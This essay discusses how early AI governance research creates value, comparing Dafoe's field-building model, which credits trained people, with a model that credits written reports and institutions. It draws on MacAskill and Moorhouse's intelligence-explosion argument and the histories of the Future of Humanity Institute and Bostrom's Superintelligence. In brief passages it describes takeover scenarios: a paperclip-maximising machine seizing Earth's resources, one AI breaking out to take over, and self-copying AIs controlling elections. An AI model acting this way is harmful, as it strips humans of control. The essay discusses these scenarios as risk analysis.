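# Training and placing people as the lasting result of early research on the AI transition

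## What research on the AI transition is for, and what it can leave behind

Research on the AI transition is the study of how societies could handle the arrival of artificial intelligence (AI) as capable as people, and the upheaval that might follow. Much of it is called AI governance, which Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, described as new and relatively neglected. Because the researchers study decisions that nobody has had to make yet, any claim that their work is useful needs a theory of impact, an account of the steps by which the work could change what happens in the world. On one such theory, the papers matter less than the people who write them, because these people learn the subject early and some rise to influential posts by the time the problems arrive.

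### The intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI that does AI research greatly speeds up technological progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use a century's worth of progress in ten years as their benchmark, and they think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century.

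They argue that AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort, which grows by about 4 per cent a year worldwide. On their figures from early 2025, the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the work that a given amount of computing power can do, at a fixed level of ability, grows about tenfold. Together, these make AI research effort grow about 25-fold a year. This adds little to the world's total research effort while AI does only a tiny share of it, but once AI does as much research as all humans together, it accounts for almost all further growth.

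Research has diminishing returns, since the easy discoveries are made first and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort. They raise this to 10,000-fold to account for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They conservatively project that research effort would grow about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

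The margin is so wide that a critic would do better to challenge the premise that AI will match human researchers at all research tasks than to dispute the arithmetic. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, MacAskill granted that a human-level AI scientist may be far off, and that countries may hold the technology back, as they have held back human cloning. It is also uncertain whether AI will improve its own software at an accelerating pace. This would require each doubling of research effort to at least double software performance. Otherwise, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last and progress would peter out. MacAskill's colleague Tom Davidson puts the odds of acceleration at about even.

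Fast progress is a problem for governments because people do not speed up along with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 squeezed into a decade. The bombing of Hiroshima would come three months after the launch of the Manhattan Project, and President Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev over Cuba. They suggest the effect on decisions would be much the same if technology had kept its historical pace and everybody had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

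### Problems that would outlast alignment

Alignment is the task of making AI do what its developers intend. A post-AGI challenge is any other problem that arises from AI as capable as people, and solving alignment would not remove it. Three of the cases MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss illustrate the range.

One risk is concentrated power. A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If AI systems did those jobs and always obeyed him, he would not need anyone's consent. Alignment does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because more obedient systems would make the dictator more secure.

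AI systems might come to have experiences that matter morally, and there is no agreed test for whether they do. Companies will have commercial reasons both to build AI companions that act as if they had feelings and to train AI systems to deny having any. Rights for digital minds would also be hard to design. If each running copy of an AI had one vote, for instance, the system that copied itself fastest would control elections.

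Another topic is the governance of space. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the first country or company to build industry off the planet could outgrow all its rivals without attacking any of them. International law governs who may take which resources in space, but most people who work on space law are not thinking about AI.

### Why not wait for better AI?

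MacAskill and Moorhouse think, for several reasons, that some problems should not be left for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to solve. The argument for waiting is that if superintelligence is misaligned, it takes over and problems other than alignment hardly matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve them better than anyone could today. They accept this argument for some kinds of work, such as searching by hand for new drugs, which has limited value if AI will soon do it far faster.

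- Some challenges come too early. A small group could seize a country with AI of middling ability, and the superintelligence that came afterwards would answer to that group.
- Some opportunities close. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.
- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of all future power to a one-in-five chance of the whole, but a country that has already won has no reason to share.
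- Some things are slow whatever the technology. Treaties take years to negotiate and officials serve terms of years. People also take years to learn a subject, and if humans still make the large decisions, they will make them partly on what they already know.

The slowness of human learning is the reason that bears most directly on training. Because people learn slowly, whoever holds office in the crucial years should know the subject beforehand. That is as good an argument for teaching the officials and executives already in line for those posts as for training newcomers and hoping that they rise. MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask for a few people with deep knowledge of each challenge, but they give the idea only two sentences, and their stated purpose is to find out sooner which challenges matter and what, if anything, to do about them now.

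Another form of the case for waiting is that if AI advisers come to know more than any human expert, the knowledge people build up today may become obsolete, like the drugs found by hand. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the partial answer that procurement rules and worries about data privacy may keep the best AI out of government offices, and that officials may distrust it even where they can use it. Officials already choose their human advisers in large part for acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology, so a trusted person could matter even if an AI knew more.

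### Texts, tools, institutions and people

For Dafoe, research helps if it has supplied something that improves an important decision by the time somebody, perhaps a chief executive, a general or a head of state, makes it. His list of what research can supply ranges from technical solutions to competent advisers and their connections. Most of the items can be grouped as texts, tools, institutions or people.

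A text can influence people who don't know its source. MacAskill attended the seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and thought they were unrealistic. He now considers the book enormously influential, and says that most people who use its ideas don't know where they came from. Tools would include AI systems that check arguments or make forecasts for officials. Institutions include treaties, laws and standing rules, such as an agreement made in advance to treat the intelligence explosion as having begun once AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers.

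People carry expertise, contacts and standing with them. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* advises beginners to build skills, networks and credentials they can use when an opportunity comes, rather than aim at one particular job. There are few places to build these for work on post-AGI challenges. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill described the pipeline of courses, fellowships and placements into many of these areas as "almost nonexistent".

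These products overlap, since anyone who writes a report on space law learns some space law. But a report can go unread for twenty years and still be available when somebody needs it, whereas a person who leaves for another career takes the knowledge with them.

### Five conditions for changing a decision

Before a trained person can change an important decision, five things have to go right, and each matters only if the earlier ones have:

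1. The person stays in the field.
2. The person holds a relevant post when the decision comes.
3. The person knows something that fits the problem.
4. The others involved in the decision heed the person.
5. The person decides or advises differently from whoever would otherwise have held the post.

Let *p*₁ be the probability of the first condition, *p*₂ the probability of the second among people who meet the first, and so on. The chance that training one person changes the decision is then *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

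| Condition | Invented probability | People left out of 1,000 trained |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the field | 0.6 | 600 |
| Holds a relevant post at the time | 0.05 | 30 |
| Has knowledge that fits | 0.5 | 15 |
| Gets a hearing | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Decides or advises differently | 0.5 | 2.25 |

The product is 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.00225, or about one changed decision for every 444 people trained.

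Whether that is a good return depends on the stakes. Suppose training costs $50,000 per person, another invented figure. Each changed decision then costs about $22 million, which is far too much for a routine procurement rule but very little for a decision that keeps a country from dictatorship. An advocate can always justify a small probability by imagining large enough stakes, so the probabilities need more scrutiny. A changed decision may also be a worse one. 80,000 Hours' career profile *AI policy in the US government* lists a higher risk of accidental harm than on most other governance paths among the drawbacks of such work. If a third of the changed decisions each did as much harm as each of the others did good, it would take about 1,333 trained people, not 444, to gain the equivalent of one good decision.

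The rest of the case depends on the weakest factor, which in this example is the chance of holding a relevant post. If every trained person stayed in the field, the yield would improve only from one in 444 to one in 267. If the chance of holding a relevant post rose from 0.05 to 0.5, the yield would improve tenfold. But that chance may be hard to raise, because posts are limited. If there were 100 relevant posts, trained people would fill them all once about 3,300 had been trained, and the invented rates could not hold beyond that point. Timing makes this condition even harder to meet. The same career profile gives one reason for working in government: openings for new policy appear and vanish quickly, and people on the inside can act when they appear. It also warns of low job security and high turnover. Someone who spends four of the next twenty years in the right office has a one-in-five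 chance of being there in a year picked at random.

The probabilities are also conditional. A minister who picks advisers for their loyalty will listen to them readily, but they will mostly give the advice any other loyal adviser would have given. A high probability for the fourth condition can therefore lead to a low one for the fifth, and anyone who estimates the two separately and multiplies them will get too large an answer.

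In Dafoe's account, the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946 did not suffer from a lack of knowledge. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, drew on the technical expertise of Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. But General Groves nearly scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it poorly. Dafoe concludes that experts need trusted access to people with power, as well as knowledge they can adapt to the diplomatic problem at hand.

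The five conditions leave out some routes to influence. A trained person may face several important decisions in one post, or teach a colleague who ends up in a better post. Both would raise the yield, and anyone who relies on them should quantify them too.

### Two ways to overestimate the effect

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person or programme. Changing a stranger's tyre makes much more difference on an empty mountain road at night than outside a garage. The fifth condition applies this comparison to the post, because somebody else would have held it and might have decided the same way. A training programme needs a second comparison, because some of its graduates would have entered the field and reached the same posts without it. If half of the graduates who change a decision in the invented example would have done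 so, the programme could be credited with one changed decision for every 889 people trained.

Selection on success is the error of judging a path only by the people who succeeded on it. If you ask the restaurant owners on a busy street whether opening a restaurant is a good idea, you will hear only from people whose restaurants survived. In the invented example, a researcher who interviewed the 30 people in relevant posts would find 30 impressive careers and miss the other 970 people, of whom 400 left the field and 570 stayed without reaching such a post. As evidence for the power of texts, MacAskill's story about *Superintelligence* has the same weakness, since few people have reason to remember the seminars that had no lasting effect.

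### The rival views

Dafoe holds that most of the value of AI governance research lies in the people it trains and the networks and standing they gain. He calls this the field-building model and contrasts it with a product model, which locates the value in written answers. Those who put texts and institutions first reply that a good rule or report outlasts a career and does not depend on who is present when decisions are made. Others doubt that there is time, because advanced AI may arrive before the people now in training reach influential positions. Another objection is that superintelligence will solve the remaining problems, so little of this early work is worth doing apart from work on alignment.

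## The case that trained people are the main output

In his September 2020 essay, Dafoe, who then led the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest case for valuing research by the people it produces. He started from a model in which research first creates assets, and somebody later uses them to make an important decision.

The model does not by itself favour people over papers. It becomes an argument for people when nobody can predict what the decision will be about, because an expert, unlike a finished report, can address questions that arise after her training.

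### Two models of research

Funders who follow the product model pay for answers to specific questions. Dafoe thinks this suits applied research on a well-defined problem, such as the search for a COVID-19 vaccine. Everybody knew what the vaccine had to do, and a working one would have repaid its cost even if every scientist involved had then retired. He thinks researchers' incentives lead them to help spread the model beyond such cases. Researchers applying for grants need a concrete story about what the money will buy, and their careers depend heavily on publications.

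The field-building model counts five other assets:

- Research brings people with diverse expertise to AI governance. A specialist in arms control, say, starts to think about AI.
- Researchers become more competent as they work, even if the paper turns out badly.
- People with thoughtful views on the long-term risks gain authority and prestige.
- The field grows. It gets a wider network, better access to talented people, clearer careers and more room for juniors.
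- Senior researchers screen, train, credential and place junior ones.

Training in the ordinary sense accounts for only part of this. Screening helps employers identify good applicants but adds nothing to what a young researcher knows, and a demanding entrance exam might do the same job for less money. Prestige is partly competitive, because a minister has time to hear only a few experts, and one who gains access may displace another.

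### The 80 per cent estimate

Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. For AI safety research he puts the product's share higher, but still below half. Both figures are his own judgements, made without data, and he had an interest in the answer because he ran an organisation that trained junior researchers. They are useful as an insider's view that papers are the smaller part of what such an organisation produces, but "80 per cent" is little more informative here than "most".

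It is also unclear how to divide the value between people and papers. Suppose a report alone is worth 10, an expert alone is worth 20, and the two together are worth 100. Losing the expert would reduce the value by 90 and losing the report would reduce it by 80, so an advocate of either could claim at least 80 per cent of the total. Dividing equally the 70 that comes from combining them would credit the expert with 55 and the report with 45. These numbers are invented, but the difficulty arises whenever people and papers depend on each other, as Dafoe thinks they do. A funder with $100,000 can ignore the shares and ask how much more good the money would do as a fellowship than as a commissioned report.

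The estimate should also change with time. In a footnote, Dafoe says the product model fits better as a problem becomes clearer, grows urgent and needs a written solution. His extreme example is drafting a constitution for an important new institution, and even there he expects the drafters' unwritten knowledge to matter a great deal. A figure from 2020, when the field was small and its problems were vague, may therefore be too high for a year in which a legislature is considering a bill.

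### Why plans fail and planning helps

Dafoe's best argument concerns international control of AI. Countries might one day compete so hard over AI, above all military AI, that they endanger everyone and need an agreement to stop. Dafoe predicts that any blueprint for such an agreement written many years ahead will almost certainly fail, because too much is unknown. The drafter would have to guess how strong governments will be, what the dangers are, whether leaders believe in them, where in AI research anyone could impose a limit, and how the great powers will relate to one another. If each of these five unknowns had only three possible answers, the drafter would have to plan for 243 situations.

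Yet Dafoe thinks trying to write the blueprint is worthwhile, and he quotes Eisenhower's maxim that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". Someone who has tried to design an agreement knows where the difficulties are and which ideas fail when examined closely. Dafoe offers himself as an example. He has learnt a great deal about international control from research, reading and conversation. He finds this knowledge hard to write down, but believes he could draw on the most important lessons in whatever situation arose.

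The weak point is that only Dafoe can see what he has learnt. People often overestimate how well they understand a subject, and researchers who have spent years on one have a strong motive to believe that the time was useful. A crisis exercise could test whether it was. Organisers would give an unfamiliar scenario to experienced researchers and to equally able newcomers who had spent a week reading, and judges would compare their advice without knowing which group it came from. If the newcomers did as well, the case for building competence years in advance would be much weaker.

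The uncertainty that makes a detailed blueprint unreliable also makes it hard to choose whom to train. If ten kinds of expertise might matter and only two will, four-fifths of the specialists will have prepared for the wrong problem. Dafoe accepts this and asks for people with varied expertise who can adapt what they know. That makes the plan more robust but more expensive, unless expertise carries over well from one problem to another.

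How diverse the portfolio must be depends on what form advanced AI takes. If a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than any human, Dafoe thinks the priority is the safety expertise and culture of the few groups likely to build it. If AI instead spreads through the economy as electricity did, it could cause many kinds of harm. For example, better sensors might expose nuclear forces to a first strike, or cheap surveillance might keep dictators in power. The field would then need specialists in deterrence, competition law and many other subjects, with close ties to computer scientists and policymakers. His argument for a broad field is therefore strongest if AI arrives gradually, which would also give the specialists more time to reach useful posts.

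### The attempt to control nuclear weapons

Dafoe tests his view against the early history of the atomic bomb. H. G. Wells imagined such bombs in 1913, and Dafoe credits him with helping the physicist Leo Szilard and others foresee that only global control could prevent a dangerous arms race. But nobody writing in 1913 could have drafted a workable treaty. In 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on bargaining between Washington and Moscow over Eastern Europe, on espionage, on the rules of the new United Nations, on what businesses hoped to earn from nuclear energy, and on the peculiarities of Truman and Stalin.

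Wells doesn't fit well with the theory that people are the main output of early research. He was a novelist with no say in nuclear policy, and he influenced Szilard through a text that was three decades old when that influence mattered most. Dafoe could reply that Wells supplied a warning, which needs far less detail than a treaty. If so, early texts can help people recognize a danger but not decide how to respond to it.

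The detailed plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, came only in 1946 and drew on the expertise of Bush and Oppenheimer. It proposed that an international authority own and run the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position at the United Nations, and Baruch added penalties that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own atomic bomb in 1949.

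So the experts were present, they adapted what they knew to the problem, and control still failed. Dafoe's point about trusted access would explain this, if the experts lost theirs when Baruch took over. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any success can be credited to the experts and any failure blamed on their lack of access. It also changes the remedy. Ten more physicists as good as Oppenheimer would not have helped if the president was going to pick Baruch anyway. Influence over the president's choice would have helped, but a research field may be poorly placed to supply that.

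General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had the expertise and the access. According to Dafoe, he did much to persuade American decision-makers, wrongly, that their country would keep its nuclear monopoly for a long time. He could do this because he controlled the information about the weapons and the world's nuclear supplies. A well-placed expert can do great harm when nobody else can check what he says. Published estimates of how fast another country could build a bomb might have done more to correct him than another adviser would have.

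How much a better negotiator could have changed the result depends on what Stalin wanted. If he was determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans offered, no American expert could have secured an agreement, and Baruch's clumsiness made little difference. If he was open to a deal, appointing Baruch may have been one of the most damaging decisions of the century. Dafoe lists both the rivalry between the two countries and the failings of individuals as causes, but does not say how much he blames each. His example works only if the individuals mattered, and evidence about Soviet intentions would help settle that far more than evidence about Baruch's manner.

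The case is also hard to use in defence of governance research, because Bush and Oppenheimer learnt what they knew mainly by running wartime science and building the weapon. If AI follows the same pattern, the people who write the serious plan will be engineers and managers from AI companies, whom a government can call in when it needs them. Governance researchers would then have to show that they add something the engineers lack, such as knowledge of how treaties fail. The history is good evidence for Dafoe's claim that early blueprints do not hold up as events unfold, but much weaker evidence for his claim that training governance experts is the answer.

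### Why researchers should still aim at good papers

Dafoe thinks it would probably be a mistake to stop worrying about papers and run courses instead, even if papers carry only a fifth of the value. He compares AI governance with basic science, where governments award grants mainly on the merits of the research but justify the spending largely by its by-products, such as a national supply of experts and the ability to absorb discoveries made elsewhere. The economics of basic research offers a way to test this comparison.

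Trying to produce influential experts directly, rather than as a by-product of research, might fail for several reasons. A researcher who wants a correct answer has to find out where her first idea was wrong, and much of her competence comes from doing so. Someone who mainly wants to become an influential expert can get by on confident summaries of what others think. Funders cannot observe good judgement directly, but they can ask a specialist to check a paper for mistakes. And an expert whose reputation rests on weak papers may lose it as soon as a hostile reader examines them.

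The two models therefore usually justify the same work. They differ when the best way to get an answer is not the best way to train somebody. Suppose a funder must choose between a professor who would write an excellent report on AI verification in six months and a newcomer who would take two years to write a decent one. A funder using the product model would choose the professor. One using the field-building model might choose the newcomer, who would end the two years with knowledge the professor already had. The field-building model can even justify paying someone to work through a question that others have already answered, which would waste money if only the answer mattered.

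Field-builders can abuse this latitude by claiming that any disappointing project trained its staff, which is harder to check than the quality of a report. A funder who accepts the model should ask at the start what the researchers ought to be able to do by the end, and then check whether they can do it.

### Experts for neglected problems

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask for more experts, but mainly to find out which challenges need work now. Their argument would hold even if none of these experts ever took office, provided somebody acted on what they found.

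MacAskill and Moorhouse extend this argument to subjects they would otherwise leave for later. Nanotechnology, for example, will probably arrive so late in an intelligence explosion that preparing for it now has limited value. They still think some people should learn about it, because it could affect problems that arrive earlier. Training three people in nanotechnology takes few resources, and if those people conclude that the subject can wait, others can stop worrying about it.

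Teaching existing experts about AI is sometimes a better way to get such knowledge than training new recruits. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that few people specialise in space governance, so there may be only a small community to convince that AI could make space settlement urgent. Teaching a lawyer with twenty years in the field about AI might take months, whereas a new graduate would need a decade to acquire her contacts and credentials. But she may not be interested, and experts who have built careers on one view of the future can be slow to adopt another.

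MacAskill makes a broader call for recruits. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which he helped to found, he says he wants "more minds" working on how to improve the future, given that humanity survives. He warns that his proposals are brief and unvetted, and that many may prove misguided or even harmful. In many cases, he thinks the most important next step is further research. He told 80,000 Hours that the work needs "enormously more research effort", that it often cuts across many disciplines, and that universities do not really provide this kind of research.

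Neglected areas are appealing because of diminishing returns. Suppose the value of the work on a problem rises with the logarithm of the number of people doing it, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Going from two specialists to four then adds as much as going from 200 to 400, and each newcomer to the small field does about a hundred times as much good as each newcomer to the large one. This is a strong reason to consider digital minds or space governance before a crowded field of equal importance. But it holds only if a newcomer to the small field can work as well as a newcomer to the large one. Without supervisors, journals or jobs, she may spend her first years finding out what the questions are, or she may leave the field.

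One of MacAskill's examples shows how much a single informed person could achieve. He suggests in the Forethought essay that any new space law or treaty could include a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Because few negotiators think such travel is near, an advocate might get the clause in without much resistance. She would have to know that the clause was worth having and be close enough to the negotiations to propose it. Once adopted, the clause would apply whether or not she stayed in the field. Her expertise matters because it produces a lasting text, so the example supports the product model as much as the field-building one.

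In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill also agreed that his organisation might write briefs for AI models to work on once they were capable enough. If that worked, a few good briefs could replace many of the people he is asking for. He would still need people who could tell good questions from bad ones and recognise wrong answers, but that group would be smaller and more senior than the one produced by training beginners.

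### The multiplier argument

People who fund and run training programmes often defend a bolder claim, known as the multiplier argument. Suppose a researcher with 30 working years ahead of her spends one of them persuading an equally able friend to join the field for 30 years. Counting the friend's work, her contribution nearly doubles, from 30 years to 59. If she can do the same with several friends, recruiting looks far better than research.

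The arithmetic holds only if the friend is as able as she is, stays in the field, and would not have joined without her. If he would have joined three years later anyway, she has added three years of his work, and her total is 32. If he would never have joined but leaves after five years, her total is 34. The work he gives up also counts. When a public health doctor moves to AI policy, the gain is only the difference in value between the two jobs.

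Several programmes can claim credit for the same person. A student might join a university reading group, attend a conference, take a summer fellowship and then get a job in AI governance. If missing even one of the three would have made her drop out, each programme can truthfully say that it made the difference, and a funder who adds up their reports will count three careers instead of one. A funder can also make the opposite error. If any one programme would have been enough on its own, each will seem useless when studied alone, because closing it would have changed nothing, even though closing all three would have kept her out of the field. A funder needs to know which case it faces, and a survey that asks people what influenced them cannot establish this by itself.

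Chains of recruitment inflate the count further. If Ann recruits Ben, Ben recruits Cara, Cara recruits Dev and Dev recruits Ella, four people were recruited. But if each recruiter takes credit for everyone who came after, Ann claims four recruits, Ben three, Cara two and Dev one, for a total of ten.

Even an honest count does not show that the process can continue. Let *m* be the average number of further people each recruit brings in. If *m* is below 1, one person eventually leads to a total of 1/(1 − *m*) people, counting the first. That is two if *m* is 0.5, five if it is 0.8 and ten if it is 0.9, so a small error in estimating *m* can change the total a lot. A deadline also reduces the total. If each recruit needs four years before bringing in others who are ready to work, and the important decisions come in ten years, only two rounds fit. With *m* at 0.9, one person leads to about 2.7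 people instead of ten.

If *m* is above 1, the field grows until it runs short of people or posts. Suitable recruits may run out first, since the easiest to persuade tend to join early. Supervisors may also run short, because a researcher who can guide three juniors well cannot guide thirty. In government, the limit is more likely to be the number of posts. Once a post has enough qualified applicants, more recruits can only help by giving the employer a better choice. If applicants come at random from the same pool, doubling their number from ten to twenty raises the best applicant's expected rank from about the 91st percentile of the pool to the 95th. That gain might be worthwhile for an important job, but it is far less than a doubling of impact.

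The multiplier is largest where there are more funded jobs than qualified people to fill them. A new institute with ten funded jobs and four competent applicants would gain a great deal from a good training programme. The same programme would add little in a field where a hundred competent people compete for ten jobs, and the rejected applicants might take their skills to companies that are racing to build more powerful AI. If one recruit in ten did that, and did five times as much harm as each of the others did good, the ten together would do only as much net good as four recruits who all stayed in the field.

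Recruiting also takes time away from the research that, according to Dafoe, makes people competent and gives them authority. If the best researchers leave to run courses, newcomers have fewer good projects to join and fewer good papers to learn from. Researchers can avoid some of this loss by teaching part-time and by taking junior researchers onto real projects, where the same work answers a research question and teaches them how to investigate the next one.

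## The case that written answers and institutions last longer

Trained people leave the field. If 10 per cent of them do so each year, 35 of every 100 remain after ten years and 12 after twenty. Those who stay may change their minds or lose their posts, as some AI specialists in government have. A report stays available, and copying it for a thousand officials costs almost nothing. A regulator also loses staff, but their replacements take over its legal powers, budget and files.

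Texts also have an advantage of timing, because whoever gets a post can read them then, while anyone who trains future decision-makers must guess years ahead who will rise. Nick Bostrom began the work that became *Superintelligence* in 2009. Nobody looking for people to train in AI safety that year would have had much reason to choose Sam Altman, a start-up founder in his early twenties. When the book came out in 2014, Altman had just taken charge of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and could read it.

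### What survived the closure of Bostrom's institute

Bostrom wrote the book at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which he founded at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding. Sandberg (2024) tells the institute's history from the inside in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, many researchers left, and the institute closed in April 2024. Its web page still offers its reports and lists its books.

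Ough (2025) found in *The Misfit Prodigy* that the institute's researchers had largely stayed in the same field, and that dozens of former staff worked at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's rules, also survived. Only the institute itself disappeared, and Sandberg thinks better relations with the faculty might have saved it, according to *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* in The Decoder. The argument that institutions last longer therefore applies much better to a regulator with legal powers than to a research group whose host can stop it hiring.

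Texts last only if somebody publishes them. In 2019 FHI's staff listed things that might ruin their institute and voted on them. According to Ough, the list seems to have stayed in a private Google document. One suggestion on it was that too much of their research stayed in such documents. That suggestion got ten votes, and none got more than fifteen.

A published text can also become obsolete. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, warns that it will soon be out of date. It estimates that it covers at most 70 per cent of the work on many of the field's questions, and it leaves out most unpublished work. If events make a tenth of all reports on AI useless each year, reports lose their value as fast as the people in the opening example leave, even though every copy survives.

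### Who used the ideas in *Superintelligence*

MacAskill changed his mind about the seminars behind the book, and in the 80,000 Hours interview he cites the influence of that early work as one reason for his own research on neglected problems. He is well placed to judge, but he is describing a general impression. Tracing particular ideas from the book to particular readers would better test whether the text itself had that influence.

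One idea is that a machine could destroy humanity without any ill will. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, including those that people need to live. Bostrom's standard example is a machine that improves a paperclip factory by turning the Earth, and then parts of space, into more factories. A modest goal may not prevent this. If the machine has to make exactly 1,000 paperclips, it can never be certain it has counted correctly, so it may seize everything within reach to check again.

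Altman made the same argument in his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, pointing out that people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. He recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic, and later that year he helped found OpenAI.

In this case, much of the influence on Altman probably came from the book itself, since he named it and was not part of Bostrom's institute. But he had evidently seen other material on the topic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, had been warning about such machines for years, and Bostrom had set out the argument in a 2012 paper. Without the book, Altman might have reached the same view somewhat later or held it less firmly.

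Other people in the industry met Bostrom's ideas before the book was finished. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at FHI's conference in January 2011, where participants received an early draft. Sandberg also describes a study group that discussed the work in progress, and FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers while Bostrom was writing. Crediting only the book leaves out the people who helped improve it and the meetings where its first readers heard about it.

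The other idea is about races. One way to develop superintelligence safely might be to take small steps, so that machines with values people trust could test each slightly cleverer successor. Bostrom warned that whoever wins a race is unlikely to have taken this much care. The British investor Ian Hogarth called this warning "terrifying" in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, undated notes that he posted for friends after finishing the book on a flight. In April 2023 he attacked the race to build "God-like" AI in the *Financial Times*, and two months later the British government announced that he would lead its new AI taskforce, with £100 million to spend.

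In a TIME profile, *Ian Hogarth* (2023), Hogarth traced his unease to the time he had spent with people building AI companies, more than 50 of which he had invested in. The book may also have influenced him, because a reader who already knows why races are dangerous will recognise one when he sees it. But it did not give him his money, contacts or reputation as an expert, and without those the government would hardly have appointed him to the taskforce.

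Hogarth's notes also mention Bostrom's question of how everyone could share the wealth that superintelligence would create. Bostrom's colleagues developed this question into a detailed proposal in 2020, when Cullen O'Keefe, Dafoe and four others published a plan for a "windfall clause" to spread the gains from advanced AI widely instead of leaving them with private owners. So the book was good at convincing outsiders, but people who could talk to Bostrom did more to turn his ideas into policy.

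The book also helped raise money to pay for people. By Sandberg's figures, FHI raised about £4.2 million in its first decade. In 2017 and 2018, after the book's success, Open Philanthropy alone gave it nearly £15 million. Rapid progress in AI must also have helped, so nobody can say how much of this money the book brought in. Much of the larger grant remained unspent because the faculty was slow to hire and then stopped hiring.

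### Claims that can always wait for more evidence

Another argument for written answers is that specialists can check them sooner than anyone can judge the effects of training people. Suppose a funder asks in 2026 what the people whose training it funded in 2018 have changed. The programme's director can reply that they are still junior and will have influence by 2036, and in 2036 she can push the date back again. A specialist, by contrast, can look for mistakes in a report within a month of receiving it.

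Some old answers can also be checked against events. Before he founded FHI, Bostrom predicted that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. Anyone can now compare this prediction with the computers that companies built. The comparison is not simple, since it depends on how much computing the brain does, but critics at least have a specific claim to dispute.

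Evidence can still weaken the director's claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the funder begins by thinking the programme is equally likely to work or to do nothing, and that if it works, there is a 10 per cent chance each year that one of its graduates clearly changes an important decision. After ten years without such a case, the funder should lower the chance that the programme works to about 26 per cent, and after twenty years to about 11 per cent. But if the director says at the outset that nobody will reach a senior post for ten years, ten years without a case are no evidence either way, and by then the funder may have paid for ten groups of graduates.

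Programmes that prepare people for an intelligence explosion have a natural deadline, because influence that comes after the important decisions is no use for that purpose. But once the deadline has passed, it is too late to spend the money on something else. A director's claim that her programme works is much easier to test if she commits at the outset to a date for the first results.

The objection also applies to texts more than its supporters suggest. It compares the quality of a text, which a specialist can check now, with the influence of people, which takes years to appear, but a text's influence takes years to appear too. MacAskill sat in the seminars for *Superintelligence* and did not foresee the book's influence, and anyone defending an unread report can say that the right reader has not found it yet. When Ough asked Bostrom about FHI's record, which included Bostrom's own bestseller,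 he answered that it was "too early to tell".

The influence of written work is easier to trace than that of spoken advice. In *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, the research organisation Convergence Analysis claims that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes some of Convergence's recommendations and wording. Anyone with both documents could check that, but nobody can check what an adviser told a minister in private. Even identical wording would not prove that Convergence made a difference, though, because other organisations might have asked for the same thing.

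### Texts need readers, and institutions need staff

A text cannot help anyone who misunderstands it. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Brundage complained that people often misrepresented Bostrom's ideas despite the attention the book received. *Superintelligence Reading Group* is part of a series of weekly online discussions in which some readers worked through the book together, following a guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The more help readers need from people who understand a subject, the less a text can replace those people.

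Readers may also understand a warning and act on it in a way its author would not want. Elektor's *OpenAI* relates that at the company's founding, Altman said he wanted everyone to have free use of AI, so that no single system would be vastly more powerful than any person. Bostrom, too, had warned that one project might come to dominate all others. But a new company that tries to prevent this also adds a competitor to the race. Ough raises the possibility that Altman and other chief executives would have thought less about the power of AGI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. If Bostrom had been advising Altman, he could at least have objected.

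Experts can also change their minds. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, told Ough that the forecast of one machine breaking out and taking over now looks outdated, because AI seems to be developing as many separate systems, though he added that this could reverse. In a 2019 report, Bostrom's colleague Eric Drexler had criticised the focus on single machines with their own goals. A minister advised by Drexler would have heard about the problem, but one who had only Bostrom's 2014 book would not. Even a sound text may have no effect, as happened with some governments' pandemic plans.

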